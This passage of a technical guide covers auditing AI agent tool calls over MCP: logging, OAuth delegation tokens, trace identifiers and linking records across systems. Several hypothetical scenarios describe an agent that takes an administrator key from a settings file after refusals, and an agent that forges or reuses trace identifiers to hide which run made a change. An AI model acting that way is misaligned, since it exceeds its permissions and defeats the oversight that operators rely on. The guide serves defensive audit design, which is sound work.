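| Rows or bytes affected | The scale of the action: one customer or 40,000 |
| Caller | The person and the agent program behind the call |
| Token identifier | Which entry in the identity log to look for |
| Run identifier | Which model trace to read |

Bishop Fox's training server keeps both a short log and a detailed log. For one call, the short log recorded the time, the session, the tool `web_fetch` and the status "ok". The detailed log also recorded that the tool had fetched `/metadata/admin-temp-token` from an internal address and received a 124-byte response. Someone reading only the short log could not have distinguished this request for an administrator's credential from a visit to a help page.

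An MCP tool definition has no version number, so the server should log its own software version and a digest of the definition. A digest is a short value computed from a piece of text, and it will almost certainly change if the text does. The entry should also include the server's address, because two servers may both offer a tool called `search`.

The NSA recommends logging the exact arguments and, where feasible, digests of the results. Where privacy rules prevent logging the exact arguments, a server can log a digest of them instead. An investigator can then compute the digest of "21 Mill Lane" from the model trace and check that it matches the log, but cannot recover the address from the digest if the trace is missing. Short values, however, can be recovered from their digests. There are only 10,000 possible four-digit customer numbers, so anyone can compute all their digests and find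 the one that matches. A keyed digest prevents this because computing it requires a secret key.

The object a tool call acts on may differ from what the call's arguments contain. MCP no longer has sessions, so Model Context Protocol suggests that a server give the model a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket, which the model includes in later calls. A log entry with only the handle is of little use once the basket has expired, so the server should also log what the handle stood for. The server can log the run identifier only if the harness sends it.

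The server should write one entry when the call arrives and another when it finishes, as Bishop Fox's detailed log does. If the server crashes halfway through a change, the first entry will show that the change may have begun. The harness may then restart a local server and send the call again, and without the first entry, the second attempt would look like the only one. A server can also reply that it needs more information, such as the user's confirmation, and the harness then repeats the call under a new request number. Logging the first result as "input required" keeps an investigator from counting one change as two.

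### Why refused calls belong in the log

Suppose an agent with permission to read single records calls `export_customers` 15 times, and the server refuses each time. The agent then finds an administrator's key in a settings file, and the 16th call succeeds. A log of only successful calls would contain one export by an administrator, which might be normal. If the log also includes the refusals, it shows when the attempts began, which token the agent used first and when it changed to another.

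The component that refuses a call has to log the refusal, because the components behind it never receive the call. If the clerk refuses a call on screen, the only record will be in the harness, and if the gateway blocks an export, neither the server nor the database will have an entry. Zuplo, a gateway vendor, documents a log in which a blocked call appears as a "denied" event with the caller's identity. A separate field shows whether a failure came from the gateway, the client or the server behind the gateway, which can save an investigator from searching the wrong system.

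Most refusals have innocent causes, such as a missing or expired token. Repeated refusals are more suspicious, as are requests for a tool that the agent shouldn't have known about. An MCP server can list only the tools that the caller's token permits, so a call to an unlisted tool could come from an out-of-date list or from someone guessing names. When a call arrives without a valid token, the server cannot be sure who sent it, but it can still log the network address, the client name in the request and the reason for the refusal. It should never log tokens, since anyone who read the log could use them.

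### OWASP's guidance on missing telemetry

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes the lack of audit and telemetry (data that a system sends out about its own operation) in its list for MCP. *MCP08:2025* calls for log entries with the time, agent, session, tool, parameters, a summary of the response and, where applicable, the user's identity. It also calls for central storage and protection against tampering. This is a reasonable minimum, but it has no separate field for the decision, the object or the token. Now that MCP has removed sessions, the session field also needs a substitute, and the run identifier is the obvious choice. The page seems unfinished, since its list of references contains only the placeholder "abc".

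OWASP's guidance explains how gaps in the logs arise and how to notice them. In one scenario, a developer turns telemetry off for a testing session and uses the agent to extract pricing data. In another, nobody has enabled detailed telemetry, so an attacker who takes over a healthcare agent can export small amounts of patient data through legitimate tool calls for months. OWASP also warns against suppressing whole logs for privacy when removing or masking the sensitive fields would be enough. In the clerk's case, the server could mask the street address and still log the customer number, the caller and the result.

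Warning signs of incomplete logging include a sudden drop in the volume of telemetry, an unexplained rise in bills for outside services, and periods of active use with no log entries. An operator can check for the last of these by comparing the number of calls in the model traces with the number in the server's log. If the traces contain 900 calls to `update_address` in a day and the log contains 600, either some calls never arrived or the server failed to log them.

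Once an organisation finds a gap, OWASP recommends turning on detailed logging for the agent, tools and network, and rebuilding a minimal timeline from firewall and proxy logs. Those logs can supply times and destinations but rarely the arguments of a tool call, and they will contain nothing about a local server that only read files. OWASP therefore also recommends regular drills to test whether investigators can reconstruct events from the logs. A simple drill is to have an agent change a test customer's address, then ask a colleague who wasn't involved to find out from the logs what changed, who asked for it and which token the agent used.

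## Logging which identity and permissions the agent used

The tool log entry for the address correction records the caller, `clerk-118`, and the token, `tok-83d1`. The MCP server copied both from the access token, so its log can't show whether the clerk approved the access, when that happened, or what else the agent asked for. An investigator needs the authorisation server's identity log for those details.

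### What the authorisation server can record

An identity log for the clerk's morning might look like this:

```
09:02:10  sign-in  user=clerk-118  result=success
09:02:31  consent  user=clerk-118  client=address-helper
          requested=customers:read,customers:write,customers:delete
          granted=customers:read,customers:write
          resource=https://crm-tools.example.com
09:02:32  issue    token=tok-83d1  expires=10:02:32
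10:02:40  refresh  client=address-helper  token=tok-91c4
10:15:03  refused  client=address-helper
          requested=customers:read,customers:write,customers:delete,customers:export
10:20:00  revoke   client=address-helper  by=admin-7
```

The harness could log some of this too, since it sends the requests and receives the tokens. But the authorisation server's log covers every client, including one run by an attacker, and shows how the clerk signed in and who withdrew the access.

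A request for wide permissions may come from the harness's default behaviour rather than the model's output. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client that receives no hint about scopes asks for every scope the server advertises, which could explain the request for `customers:delete`. The request at 10:15 deserves more attention because a harness normally asks for more scopes after a server has refused a particular call, so the agent had probably just tried to export customers. The client repeats its earlier scopes in such a request, so an investigator has to compare the two lists to find the new one.

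The `resource` field shows which server the token was for. MCP clients must send it even if the authorisation server doesn't support it. An authorisation server that ignores the field may log only the scope `customers:write`, which could apply to several servers. The MCP specification doesn't cover how the authorisation server works, so what that server logs depends on the product and its settings.

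The refresh at 10:02 does not show that the clerk was at her desk. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token at each use for public clients, which are clients that cannot keep a secret, such as a program on a laptop. If the server later receives the old token and refuses it, either the harness lost a reply and tried again or someone has copied the token. The log should keep the refused attempt.

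A consent entry shows that someone using the clerk's account approved the access, but it doesn't show that the clerk read the page. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people learn to click "allow" by reflex when agents ask for approval too often.

### Four ways to give an agent authority

What an identity log shows about an agent depends on the credential the agent uses. The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use the clerk's own token. An agent on the clerk's laptop might reuse the sign-in that her browser or other programs already hold. The identity log then contains her sign-in that morning and nothing about the agent. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that no one can tell from such a log whether an employee acted or an agent acted on her behalf. The agent can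 also do anything her account can do, which for most staff is far more than correcting addresses.

MCP's usual flow is somewhat better, because the harness obtains its own token and the identity log records `address-helper` as the client. However, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Agents* (2026), this flow may authenticate only the person's consent and leave the agent itself invisible to the identity system. Palo Alto Networks sells a product for this problem, but the point is sound, because the clerk may use the same software by hand and also leave an agent running in it, and the client identifier would be the same in both cases.

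A shared service key leaves even less of a record. Suppose an administrator creates one key for the customer database and puts it in the settings of 12 agents. As NIST notes, such a key doesn't prove who is using it. The agents may never contact the authorisation server, and then the identity log has at most an entry from the day the administrator created the key. Teams share keys because it is often the fastest way to get an agent working.

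An agent can instead authenticate with its own identity, using a framework such as SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The identity log then lists every token that `address-helper` obtained, and an administrator can revoke the agent's access without locking out a person. This approach suits a nightly job that nobody specifically requested. But if an agent serves 30 clerks, the log doesn't show which clerk asked for a change.

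The organisation also has to decide how many identities to create. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for public comment on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. If the identity is fixed, hundreds of runs share a name. Giving each run a new identity separates them in the log, but someone must keep a list of which identity belonged to which run.

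With delegation, the token identifies both the clerk and the agent. The table shows the record each arrangement would leave after the same address change.

| Arrangement | Caller in the tool log | Identity log | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's own token | `clerk-118` | The clerk's sign-in | Whether the clerk or an agent acted |
| Shared service key | `crm-key` | Creation of the key, if anything | Which agent acted, and for whom |
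| The agent's own identity | `address-helper` | The agent's sign-ins and tokens | Which clerk asked |
| Delegation | `clerk-118`, through `address-helper` | The clerk's approval and the issue of the joint token | Which run acted, unless each has its own identity |

### How a token exchange records delegation

The standard way to obtain a delegated token is a token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (also known as RFC 8693), defined as an extension of OAuth. The harness starts with two tokens, one that represents the clerk and one that represents the agent. It sends both to the authorisation server:

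```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
resource=https://crm-tools.example.com
scope=customers:write
subject_token=(the clerk's token)
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=(the agent's token)
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

The subject is the person on whose behalf the agent will act, and the actor is the party that will use the new token. The authorisation server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. The clerk's token may contain a `may_act` claim, a statement in the token that names a party allowed to act for her. If another program asks to act for her, the authorisation server can refuse, and the refusal is worth logging.

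If the request passes, the authorisation server issues a new token. A common format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which is usually signed and which anyone can decode unless the issuer has also encrypted it. Decoded, the new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://crm-tools.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk-118",
  "scope": "customers:write",
  "exp": 1789376930,
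  "jti": "tok-a207",
  "act": {
    "sub": "address-helper"
  }
}
```

Here `iss` is the authorisation server that issued the token, and `aud` is the server that may accept it. The token expires at 09:08:50 on 14 September 2026, which `exp` records as a count of seconds since the start of 1970. `jti` is the token's identifier. The outer `sub` identifies the clerk, and the `sub` inside `act` identifies the agent.

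Now suppose `address-helper` only plans the work and passes the change to a second agent, `record-writer`, which calls the MCP server. The first agent calls the second with a token that names the clerk and `address-helper`. The second agent presents that token to the authorisation server as the subject token, with its own token as the actor token, and receives this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
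  "aud": "https://crm-tools.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk-118",
  "scope": "customers:write",
  "exp": 1789376945,
  "jti": "tok-b318",
  "act": {
    "sub": "record-writer",
    "act": {
      "sub": "address-helper"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent acting now, and each nested `act` identifies an earlier actor. The clerk is still the subject. An investigator can tell from this one token that `record-writer` made the call, `address-helper` gave it the work, and the authority came from the clerk.

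Jones and colleagues require the MCP server to use only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the call. Earlier actors in the chain are for information only. A company that wants to block all work that began with `address-helper` must therefore do so at the authorisation server, when the second agent asks for its token.

A token exchange can also help with the database that records every change under `crm-service`. If the database or a service in front of it accepts delegated tokens, the MCP server can exchange the token it received for one that names the clerk, the agent and the MCP server. Jones and colleagues give a similar example, in which a server exchanges an incoming token for one that works at a backend service for 60 seconds.

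The chain may be incomplete, which limits its value as evidence. The authorisation server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties, and it may leave out earlier actors, so a token that lists one agent may have passed through three. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard lacks common rules for preserving and validating the path across several exchanges.

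An exchange also doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If an administrator revokes the clerk's original token, the exchanged token may continue to work until it expires, because whether the revocation carries over depends on the product. The authorisation server should log the identifiers of the tokens it received beside the identifier of the token it issued. If a token is stolen, an investigator can then find every token that came from it. The sample tokens above lack this link because they contain only their own identifiers.

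The MCP server has to log the `act` claim as well. If its code reads only the outer `sub`, it will write `clerk-118` in its log, just as it would have without delegation.

### When the agent impersonates the user

If the harness sends the clerk's token without an actor token, the authorisation server can still issue a new token, but this one has no `act` claim:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
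  "aud": "https://crm-tools.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk-118",
  "scope": "customers:write",
  "exp": 1789376930,
  "jti": "tok-c455"
}
```

Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The MCP server cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk when either acts within the rights that the token grants. If a customer complains about the change and the clerk truthfully says that she never touched the record, the tool log will still show that she made the change.

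The identity log may still contain the exchange, with `address-helper` as the client that requested it. But this depends on whether the authorisation server made the client authenticate, which the standard leaves to the operator. Without authentication, anyone who has stolen the clerk's token can exchange it for others, and the log won't reliably identify the thief.

Impersonation is practical for an older service that supports only user accounts, because the service can accept an impersonation token without modification. It is hard to justify for a new service, since including the agent's identity adds just one token to the request and a few bytes to the reply, and can save an investigator from having to find other evidence that a person was away from her desk.

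### Checking tokens locally or online

All the examples so far assume that the authorisation server issued the token. The MCP server usually verifies this by checking the token's signature. The authorisation server signs each token with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which the MCP server can use for the check.

Checking a token locally is fast, but it bypasses the authorisation server. If an agent makes 300 calls with one token, the identity log has only one entry, which records that the token was issued. That entry would be the same if the agent had made no calls, or if someone had stolen the token and used it from another country.

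Forged tokens are a more serious problem. Someone who steals the private key can write a token for `clerk-118` with any scope, sign it on their own computer and present it to the MCP server. The signature is valid, so the server accepts the call. The authorisation server didn't issue the token, so its log has no record of it. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes a case cited by NIST in which foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

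NIST's draft guidance *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) reports that in many real cases of token compromise, account activity and log data were the only means of detection. Tool logs therefore need to include token identifiers, so that operators can set alerts for tokens with no record of being issued.

The MCP server can send each token to the authorisation server when it arrives instead of checking it locally, a process known in OAuth as introspection. The authorisation server replies whether the token is still active and, if so, whose it is and what it permits. The reply can also include the `act` claim. The identity log can then contain an entry for each check, and a revoked token stops working at the next call. An authorisation server that keeps a list of the tokens it has issued can also reject a forged token, even one with a valid signature.

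Online checking makes every tool call wait for another exchange over the network, and if the authorisation server fails, so does every tool that depends on it. The server's operator also learns when each member of staff uses each tool, which may need justifying under privacy rules. To reduce the load, many servers reuse an answer for a minute or so, but then the log omits the calls in between and a revoked token keeps working a little longer. Even a complete record of checks wouldn't include customer 4471, because the MCP server sends only the token, not the arguments of the call.

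If tokens expire after five minutes, a thief has at most five minutes to use a stolen one. An agent that works for an hour also leaves about 12 token-issue entries in the authorisation server's log, instead of the single entry an hour-long token would leave. Those entries show roughly when the agent was active, but not what it did or whether it used each token. Short lifetimes don't protect against a stolen signing key, because whoever has the key can forge tokens with any expiry time. They also require the server that issues tokens and the server that checks them to have closely matching clocks, and the agent must stop if it can't reach the authorisation server for more than a few minutes.

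The table compares the three methods for an agent that makes 300 calls in an hour.

| | Local check, one-hour token | Local check, five-minute tokens | Online check of every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the identity log | 1 issue | About 12 issues | 1 issue and 300 checks |
| How long a revoked token still works | Up to an hour | Up to 5 minutes | Until the next call |
| Token forged with a stolen key | Accepted | Accepted | Refused, if the authorisation server lists its tokens |
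| Extra requests in the hour | None | About 11 | 300 |

Five-minute tokens are usually enough for routine reading and small changes. Online checks are worth the delay for tools that export data, delete records or move money, because an agent makes few calls to them and one bad call can do great damage.

NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) to protect against token theft. The harness proves with each call that it holds its own private key, so a token copied from a log file is useless without that key. DPoP doesn't prevent forgery, because a forger who has the authorisation server's key can tie the token to their own key.

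### Current rules and proposals

MCP's current rules, from July 2026, leave much of this optional. They recommend short-lived tokens, but token exchange isn't among the standards they build on. A company can therefore follow every MCP rule and still have no record of delegation.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six refinements in the July version, one of which is useful to investigators. Before the harness opens the approval page, it must note which authorisation server it is about to use, and it must compare that name with the `iss` value in the reply if there is one. If the harness also logs the name, an investigator can see whose identity log to request. This can save a lot of time when one agent uses a dozen servers from different suppliers.

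The July rules also affect how far to trust the client's name in the identity log. The recommended registration method identifies the client by a web address, such as `https://address-helper.example.com/client.json`, from which the authorisation server fetches a description of the client. Model Context Protocol warns that this method alone cannot stop one program on a user's machine from posing as another, so on laptops the name `address-helper` in the log needs support from other evidence.

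Several people have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. In one, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token. The editor's copy gives three fields separate meanings: `client_id` is for the registered software, `sub` is for the party that gave authority, and `act.sub` is for the party that uses it. It also adds a `sub_profile` field for the type of actor, which software could use to distinguish people from agents without guessing from their names.

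Prasad and colleagues propose six ways to carry a chain of actors through successive exchanges. Some disclose the whole chain and others only part of it, because an investigator wants every name, while a company may not want an outside supplier to learn how its internal agents are organised. Both proposals are drafts by individuals, and either could change or lapse, so it would be unwise to build a permanent log format around them yet. Recording the three identities separately makes sense in any case.

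Authorisation can also involve a separate policy service. The OpenID Foundation's Authorization API, or AuthZEN, gives applications a standard way to request a decision from it. An MCP server could use the API to check whether the clerk, acting through `address-helper`, may change customer 4471. The policy service's log would then include the customer, which the authorisation server does not normally receive. Infosecurity Magazine recommends that such a record contain the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval.

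NIST has finished its general guidance on tokens but not its guide for agents. NIST (2026) announced the final token guidance on 15 September. The guidance is mainly for federal agencies and cloud providers, and covers signing-key protection, token lifetimes, revocation and logging. The work on agents began with a concept paper in February, in which Booth and colleagues asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorisation.

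That paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST followed it in October with ten design principles. They call for each agent to have an identity of its own, traceable to whoever launched it, and for a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as open for comment. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI.)

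### What Microsoft and Auth0 record

Large identity providers have started to mark agents in their logs without waiting for these standards. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, distinguishes an agent's template (a "blueprint") from a running instance of it (an "agent identity"). An agent can also have its own user account. Log entries have an `agentType` field to distinguish these cases, and a `blueprintId` that links an agent to its template.

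| `agentType` | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `agenticApp` | The blueprint |
| `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal` | The account that represents the blueprint |
| `agenticAppInstance` | An agent identity |
| `agentIDuser` | An agent's user account |
| `notAgentic` | An ordinary person, application or service |

The audit log, which covers changes to accounts and settings, records agent events under older categories. When someone creates an agent identity, the entry reads "Add service principal", the same as for an ordinary program. An investigator has to check `agentType` to tell the two apart.

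Sign-in records are just as scattered, as Microsoft keeps four kinds of sign-in log: interactive users, non-interactive users, service principals (accounts for programs) and managed identities (accounts whose credentials Microsoft manages). An agent may appear in any of them, depending on whether it signs in with a user's permissions or its own. Someone who checks only the interactive user log could easily miss an agent's activity. The admin centre has an "Is Agent" filter for finding agent sign-ins.

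Microsoft warns that monitoring rules written before these values existed don't match them, so agent sign-ins can go undetected even though they are in the log. Programs that fetch the logs through Microsoft's interface must send an extra header to receive two of the values, `agentIDuser` and `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal`.

These fields work only for agents that an organisation has set up as agents. If a developer gives an agent a clerk's password or an old service account, Entra ID will presumably mark its sign-ins `notAgentic`, since the label describes the type of account, and a search of the log for agents would miss it. The fields also identify an agent and its blueprint but not the individual run, so an agent that handles 200 requests a day appears under the same identity in all of them.

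Auth0, another identity provider, concentrates on agents that use outside services such as Google Drive and Salesforce. Its paper *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes Token Vault, a central store that holds users' tokens for those services. The agent has to return to the store whenever it needs a token, so the log can show the user's first consent, each retrieval, each refresh and any change of scope. This is a fuller record than a signed token normally leaves. Repeated refreshes at three in the morning, for example, might indicate an agent stuck in a loop or a stolen credential.

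Auth0 can also ask a user to approve a sensitive action on their phone while the agent waits. For example, an agent receives the token it needs to export a customer list only after the user approves. Auth0's log then contains the request and whether the user approved it, refused it or let it expire. Auth0 advises developers to attach the run's identifier to the request, which links the approval to that run.

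Auth0's log ends when the agent receives the token. If the agent then downloads 40 files from Google Drive, those downloads appear in Google's log, probably under the user's name. Auth0 acknowledges that storing tokens centrally doesn't fully solve this problem.

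## Linking the records through shared identifiers

To show that a token in Auth0's log was used for a download in Google's log, an investigator needs a value that appears in both. Systems seldom record such a value unless someone has set them up to do so. *The Audit Trail Mismatch* (tianpan.co) gives an invented example in which a user asks an agent to send a quarterly report to the chief financial officer. The chat program, the harness, the email tool and the email provider each log their part under their own identifiers, and no two logs share one. The engineers can only match entries by user and approximate time, so they sometimes match the wrong entries without any warning.

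### Planning the links before an incident

Nobody can add identifiers to log entries after the event, so an organisation has to plan the links in advance:

1. List every system that a call passes through, with the identifiers that each one receives and the ones it logs.
2. Give each run an identifier before its first exchange with the model. The program that launches the run should create it.
3. For each pair of neighbouring systems, choose an identifier that both will log. A second one is worth having as a check on the first.
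4. If an identifier can't cross a boundary, have the system at the boundary write the old identifier and the new one in the same entry.
5. Make a harmless test call and check that a search from any one log leads to exactly one entry in each of the others. Repeat the test with a call that fails and with two calls at once.

tianpan.co prefers a single transaction identifier, created when the user acts, which every system then writes in its own log. This works well when one company controls all the systems. An outside email provider will probably ignore the company's identifier and create its own, so the fourth step is still necessary.

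### The identifiers available

The last column of the table assumes the agent can run its own code on the harness's machine. A model that can only request tools through the harness has far less opportunity to forge anything, because the harness adds most identifiers after the model has written its output.

| Identifier | Who creates it | Records it can reach | Where it usually disappears | Could the agent forge it? |
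|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The program that launches the run | Model trace, and the others if the token contains it | At the first tool call, since MCP has no field for it | Yes, unless it is in a signed token |
| Trace | The harness's tracing code | Model trace, gateway log, tool log | At a server that ignores it or starts a new trace | Yes |
| Span | Each traced program, for its own step | That program's trace, and the next system's log as the parent | At an untraced program in between | Yes |
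| Tool call | Usually the model provider | Model trace | In the harness, which sends the server a request number instead | Yes |
| MCP session | The server, in versions before July 2026 | Model trace, gateway log, tool log | Everywhere, in the current version | It could reuse one it has seen |
| Client | The authorisation server or the software's publisher | Identity log, and the tool log if the token contains it | At a shared service key | Often, on a laptop |
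| Token | The authorisation server | Identity log, gateway log, tool log | At the database, or in a log that keeps only the user name | Not without the signing key, but it could copy a token |
| User | The identity provider | All three | At a shared account such as `crm-service` | Not in a signed token, but easily in a plain field |
| Request identifier returned by the tool | The service that received the call | That service's log, and any caller's log that keeps it | In client libraries that discard it | It could misreport one, but the service's log would not match |

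The tool-call identifier and the MCP request number are easy to confuse. The tool-call identifier is part of the model's output and looks like `call_Q7m2`. The request number is part of the message that the harness sends to the server, and is often a small integer. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a request number to be unique only among the requests from that sender that are still waiting for an answer. A harness that numbers a request 17 can therefore use 17 again an hour later, and another harness can use it at the same moment. If the harness copies the tool-call identifier into each message, the server can log it, and investigators can later use it to match the log entry to the model's tool call.

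The MCP server should log the request identifier that a service returns, alongside the token identifier. When another company runs the service, its support staff can search for that request identifier. OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.response.id` field serves the same purpose for model calls, since it holds the provider's identifier for each response.

MCP no longer has sessions, and an open connection is not a substitute because a client may send unrelated requests over it. The specification also advises clients not to start and stop a local server with each conversation, so a single process on a laptop may serve many runs. As Model Context Protocol (2026) explained before the July release, the operator of a remote server can now spread requests across several copies of it without keeping each client on the same copy, so one run's calls may be in several log files.

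Client and user identifiers narrow a search but rarely single out one agent. Ping Identity's *Security* describes an MCP server for managing the company's identity service. Investigators can find the server's actions by the administrator's name, the time and two client identifiers, one for signing in and one for obtaining a token for each tool call. This record, which Ping Identity calls a complete audit trail, leads back to a person. But if the administrator has two agents running at once, it doesn't show which agent made a change.

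### How W3C Trace Context works

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes standards for the web, including one for passing a trace identifier between programs. Under W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the caller adds a header to its request:

```
traceparent: 00-7c3e91a05bd84f26a1e07d3c58b6f294-b19f04d2c6e8357a-01
```

The header has four parts, separated by hyphens:

- `00` is the version of the format.
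- The next 32 characters are the trace identifier.
- The next 16 identify the caller's span. W3C calls this the parent identifier.
- `01` means that the caller may have recorded its step. `00` would mean that it had not, and the trace identifier in the tool log might then lead to nothing in the model trace.

When the harness sends this header to a gateway, the gateway creates its own span and records `b19f04d2c6e8357a` as the parent. When the gateway calls the server, it keeps the trace identifier but replaces the harness's span identifier with its own. The server does the same for any program it calls, so each log entry points to the step before it. A gateway that does no tracing can forward the header unchanged, and the server's entry then points directly to the harness.

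If the header is missing or malformed, the receiving program starts a new trace. A service may also start one so that outsiders can't connect a customer's requests, although W3C asks tracing vendors to minimize such restarts. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) acknowledges that traces often break for these reasons. A service that starts a new trace should log the incoming identifier beside the new one.

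W3C forbids personal information in the header, so an operator must not build trace identifiers from customer numbers. A separate specification, Baggage, lets programs pass along values they choose, such as the run identifier. This is convenient inside a company, but those values can also reach outside suppliers.

The 2021 version of Trace Context is a finished standard. According to the charter, its successor (Level 2) and Baggage were still Candidate Recommendations in August 2025, with Level 2 expected to be finished by the end of that year and Baggage by mid-2026. Level 2 adds guidance on generating identifiers and a flag for random trace identifiers, but the header above depends on neither.

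### Passing the trace identifier through MCP

Calls to a local MCP server have no web headers, so MCP puts the trace context inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. Leaving out the other `_meta` fields that the July 2026 version requires, a call might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_address",
    "arguments": {"customer": 3906, "address": "8 Station Road"},
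    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c3e91a05bd84f26a1e07d3c58b6f294-b19f04d2c6e8357a-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The specification reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` (for data specific to a tracing vendor) and `baggage`. A client that sends them must use the W3C formats, but sending them is optional.

Developers need to agree on the names because inconsistent ones can prevent records from being linked. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that led to this rule, traces and log matching would break if some developers wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead. Cole made a similar case for the Agent Client Protocol, a related standard. If one program wrote `_meta.traceparent` and the other wrote `_meta.otel.traceparent`, both would send trace identifiers but neither would find the other's.

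Even when the field is named correctly, the identifier may go no further than the server. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, which documents the protocol's Ruby library, guarantees that the library will pass the field to the server's code unchanged, but the server's developer still has to connect it to a tracing system. Client support also varies. The agent framework Strands Agents has code that adds the trace context to each message, and its documentation notes that the 2.x versions of the `mcp` package do this themselves.

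Langfuse, a tracing platform, keeps client and server traces separate unless a developer links them, and it suggests keeping them separate when different teams manage the two sides. This may suit the teams' daily work, but an investigator will want to connect the traces, so the server should at least log the incoming trace identifier. A gateway that logs only web headers will miss an identifier in `_meta`, which is part of the request body.

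### Why a trace identifier is not proof

The caller chooses the trace identifier, and the receiving server has no way to verify it. An agent that can run code could read an old identifier from a log file on its machine and send it with a new request. Any change made by that request would then appear in the tool log as part of the old run. The agent could also invent an identifier for one call, which would then seem to belong to no run. W3C warns that outsiders can make a public service's monitoring data unusable by sending it colliding trace identifiers.

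Most wrong trace identifiers probably come from bugs, such as a harness that fails to create a new one for each run, but they can mislead an investigation just as forged ones can. An investigator can use a trace identifier to quickly find entries that probably belong together, but should then confirm the match with something the caller could not have written.

### Binding a token to a run

A signed access token can provide that confirmation, because only the authorisation server can create one. For the token to identify a run, the authorisation server has to include the run identifier. One method is to give each run its own identity, such as `address-helper/run-5618`, and use it in the actor claim. Another is to keep one identity for the agent and add a separate claim:

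```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-118",
  "scope": "customers:write",
  "jti": "tok-d702",
  "act": {"sub": "address-helper"},
  "run_id": "run-5618"
}
```

The separate claim is easier to add to an existing system because rules that mention `address-helper` continue to work, but `run_id` is not a standard claim, so both the authorisation server and the MCP server need configuration to handle it. If a supplier's MCP server ignores the claim but logs the token's identifier, an investigator can still use that identifier to find the run in the identity log.

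The authorisation server must get the run identifier from something the agent can't edit. For example, the launcher could obtain a signed actor token for `run-5618` and pass it to the harness. The authorisation server could then copy the identifier from that token during the exchange. If the harness instead sends `run_id=run-5618` as a request parameter, the signature on the new token shows only that the harness requested that value.

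Harnesses often store tokens by user to avoid repeated exchanges. A second run for the same user then receives the first run's token, and all its calls appear under the wrong run. The harness should store tokens by run instead. A bearer token can still leak to another run or to a stranger, so a run-bound token shows whose permission the server accepted but doesn't prove which program presented it. Using DPoP with a different key for each run greatly reduces this uncertainty.

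Cloud accounts offer a similar option. On Amazon Web Services, a program can obtain temporary credentials by assuming a role, and it has to name the session. If the name is the run identifier, the cloud's audit log identifies the caller like this:

```
arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/address-helper/run-5618
```

The program that assumes the role chooses the session name, so the launcher should assume the role and give the agent only the temporary credentials. The agent should have no permission to assume the role itself. If the agent may later assume a second role, the launcher should also put the run identifier in the source identity field, which stays the same when the session name changes.

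### Five log entries for one call

Suppose the clerk asks for a correction to customer 3906's address, and everything works. The five systems log the entries below, with the long identifiers shortened:

```
1 MODEL TRACE   10:31:07.212  run=run-5618  trace=7c3e..f294
                span=b19f..357a  call=call_Q7m2  tool=update_address
                args={"customer":3906,"address":"8 Station Road"}

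2 IDENTITY LOG  10:31:07.298  issue  token=tok-d702  run=run-5618
                user=clerk-118  actor=address-helper

3 GATEWAY       10:31:07.415  allow  token=tok-d702  trace=7c3e..f294
                parent=b19f..357a  span=5ea2..98f4  tool=update_address

4 TOOL LOG      10:31:07.440  ok  token=tok-d702  trace=7c3e..f294
                parent=5ea2..98f4  customer=3906  db_tx=880341

5 DATABASE      10:31:07.102  tx=880341  account=crm-service
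                customer=3906  old="3 Orchard Close"  new="8 Station Road"
```

Now the customer phones to ask who changed the address. The investigator starts with the database, where the only name is `crm-service`.

1. Transaction 880341 also appears in the tool log, so the change came from the MCP server. Both entries give customer 3906.
2. The tool log's parent is `5ea2..98f4`, which is the gateway's span. The call therefore came through the gateway, which allowed it.
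3. The gateway's parent is `b19f..357a`, the span for the model's tool call. The model trace contains the requested address, and it matches the new value in the database.
4. The gateway and the tool log both contain `tok-d702`. The identity log shows that the authorisation server issued this token for `clerk-118`, with `address-helper` as the actor.
5. The identity log and the model trace both give `run-5618`.

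The last step is to check the trace identifier. The investigator has followed both the spans and the token to the same run. If another run had copied the trace identifier, its token would have led to a different run.

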